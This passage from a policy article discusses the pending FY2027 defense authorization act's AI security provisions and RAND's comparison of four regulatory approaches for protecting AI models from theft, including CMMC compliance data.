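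Congress has not finished the next defense authorization act. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212 on July 22, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill a week earlier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November. If Congress doesn't pass one by January 3, 2027, the bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start over. Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the defense spending bill to be settled at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

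A House subcommittee's draft of the bill, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes a program for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon and a framework for quickly putting new models on Pentagon systems. The draft's own Section 1513 covers autonomous weapons and is unrelated to the Section 1513 that Congress passed in 2025. The draft's summary mentions no change to the earlier section.

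### RAND's four approaches

Section 1513 uses the Pentagon's purchasing power, but the government has other options. In a 2025 study, Mitch and colleagues examined seven security regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and the security field. They then compared and rated four approaches for AI. The ratings are the team's judgments, since nobody has tried three of the approaches.

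| Approach | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
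| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Section 1513 is closest to authorization for federal use, but RAND's version would cover the whole federal government and have outside assessors check each developer. Section 1513 applies only to Pentagon contracts, so a company can avoid it and still sell to every civilian agency. Congress also asked for a stricter top tier than RAND thought a voluntary scheme could easily sustain.

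The study also identifies four things that a security regime needs: capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Regimes that were weak in one of these had more security gaps. Section 1513 is incomplete by this standard. It directs the Pentagon to write requirements, but the suspension of CMMC's second phase has removed the most obvious way to verify compliance. The main penalty would be losing a contract, and Anthropic has shown that a leading developer can survive that.

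A legal mandate could cover much more of the company in the example, including the consumer version, the overseas data centers and the stronger model, because it would depend on what a model can do and not on who bought it. RAND's version would require a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models and submit security plans, and the institute would inspect their sites, try to break into their systems, and suspend operations if necessary.

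This is the only one of the four approaches that RAND expects to set standards high enough to protect against state attackers, and it would cost companies the most. But RAND's high rating for compliance may be too generous. A regulator needs inspectors who understand AI systems, and they are hard to hire because AI companies pay so well. The Pentagon also suspended CMMC's outside assessments after contractors complained about the cost, even though CMMC, too, had firm legal authority. AI companies are richer than machine shops and could lobby much harder.

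Industry certification would draw on people who know what works inside an AI company. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* could supply some of the requirements. But a developer can refuse to join, or leave when the rules become expensive, so the certifying body has a reason to keep the rules lenient.

Customers such as banks and cloud providers could make certification harder for AI developers to refuse by asking for it. The assessment firm Redspin surveyed defense contractors after the Pentagon announced its pause, and 78.2 percent were still working toward CMMC certification or already had a Level 2 certificate, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin sells these assessments, and many companies probably expected the Pentagon to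 require them again. But the survey suggests that private buyers can maintain a security standard after the government stops requiring it.

Most current federal policy is self-regulation with government help. Besides the executive order, Section 6601 of the 2026 defense act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by other countries. RAND also suggests giving developers access to government vetting programs and to government teams that test their defenses. These measures would help even a company that already wanted to protect its models, but they would not require a company to spend money on security if it preferred to buy more chips.

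Crowell & Moring expects that the Pentagon's rules may become standard practice well beyond national security work. This is most likely for training systems, because a company won't want to build one secure set for the government's model and a less secure set for its other models. It is least likely for the data centers that serve the public, because companies already know how to keep the government's copy of a model separate from those. If the Pentagon writes good requirements for training systems, Congress could later apply them by law to any developer whose models pass a danger threshold, whether or not the Pentagon has bought those models.
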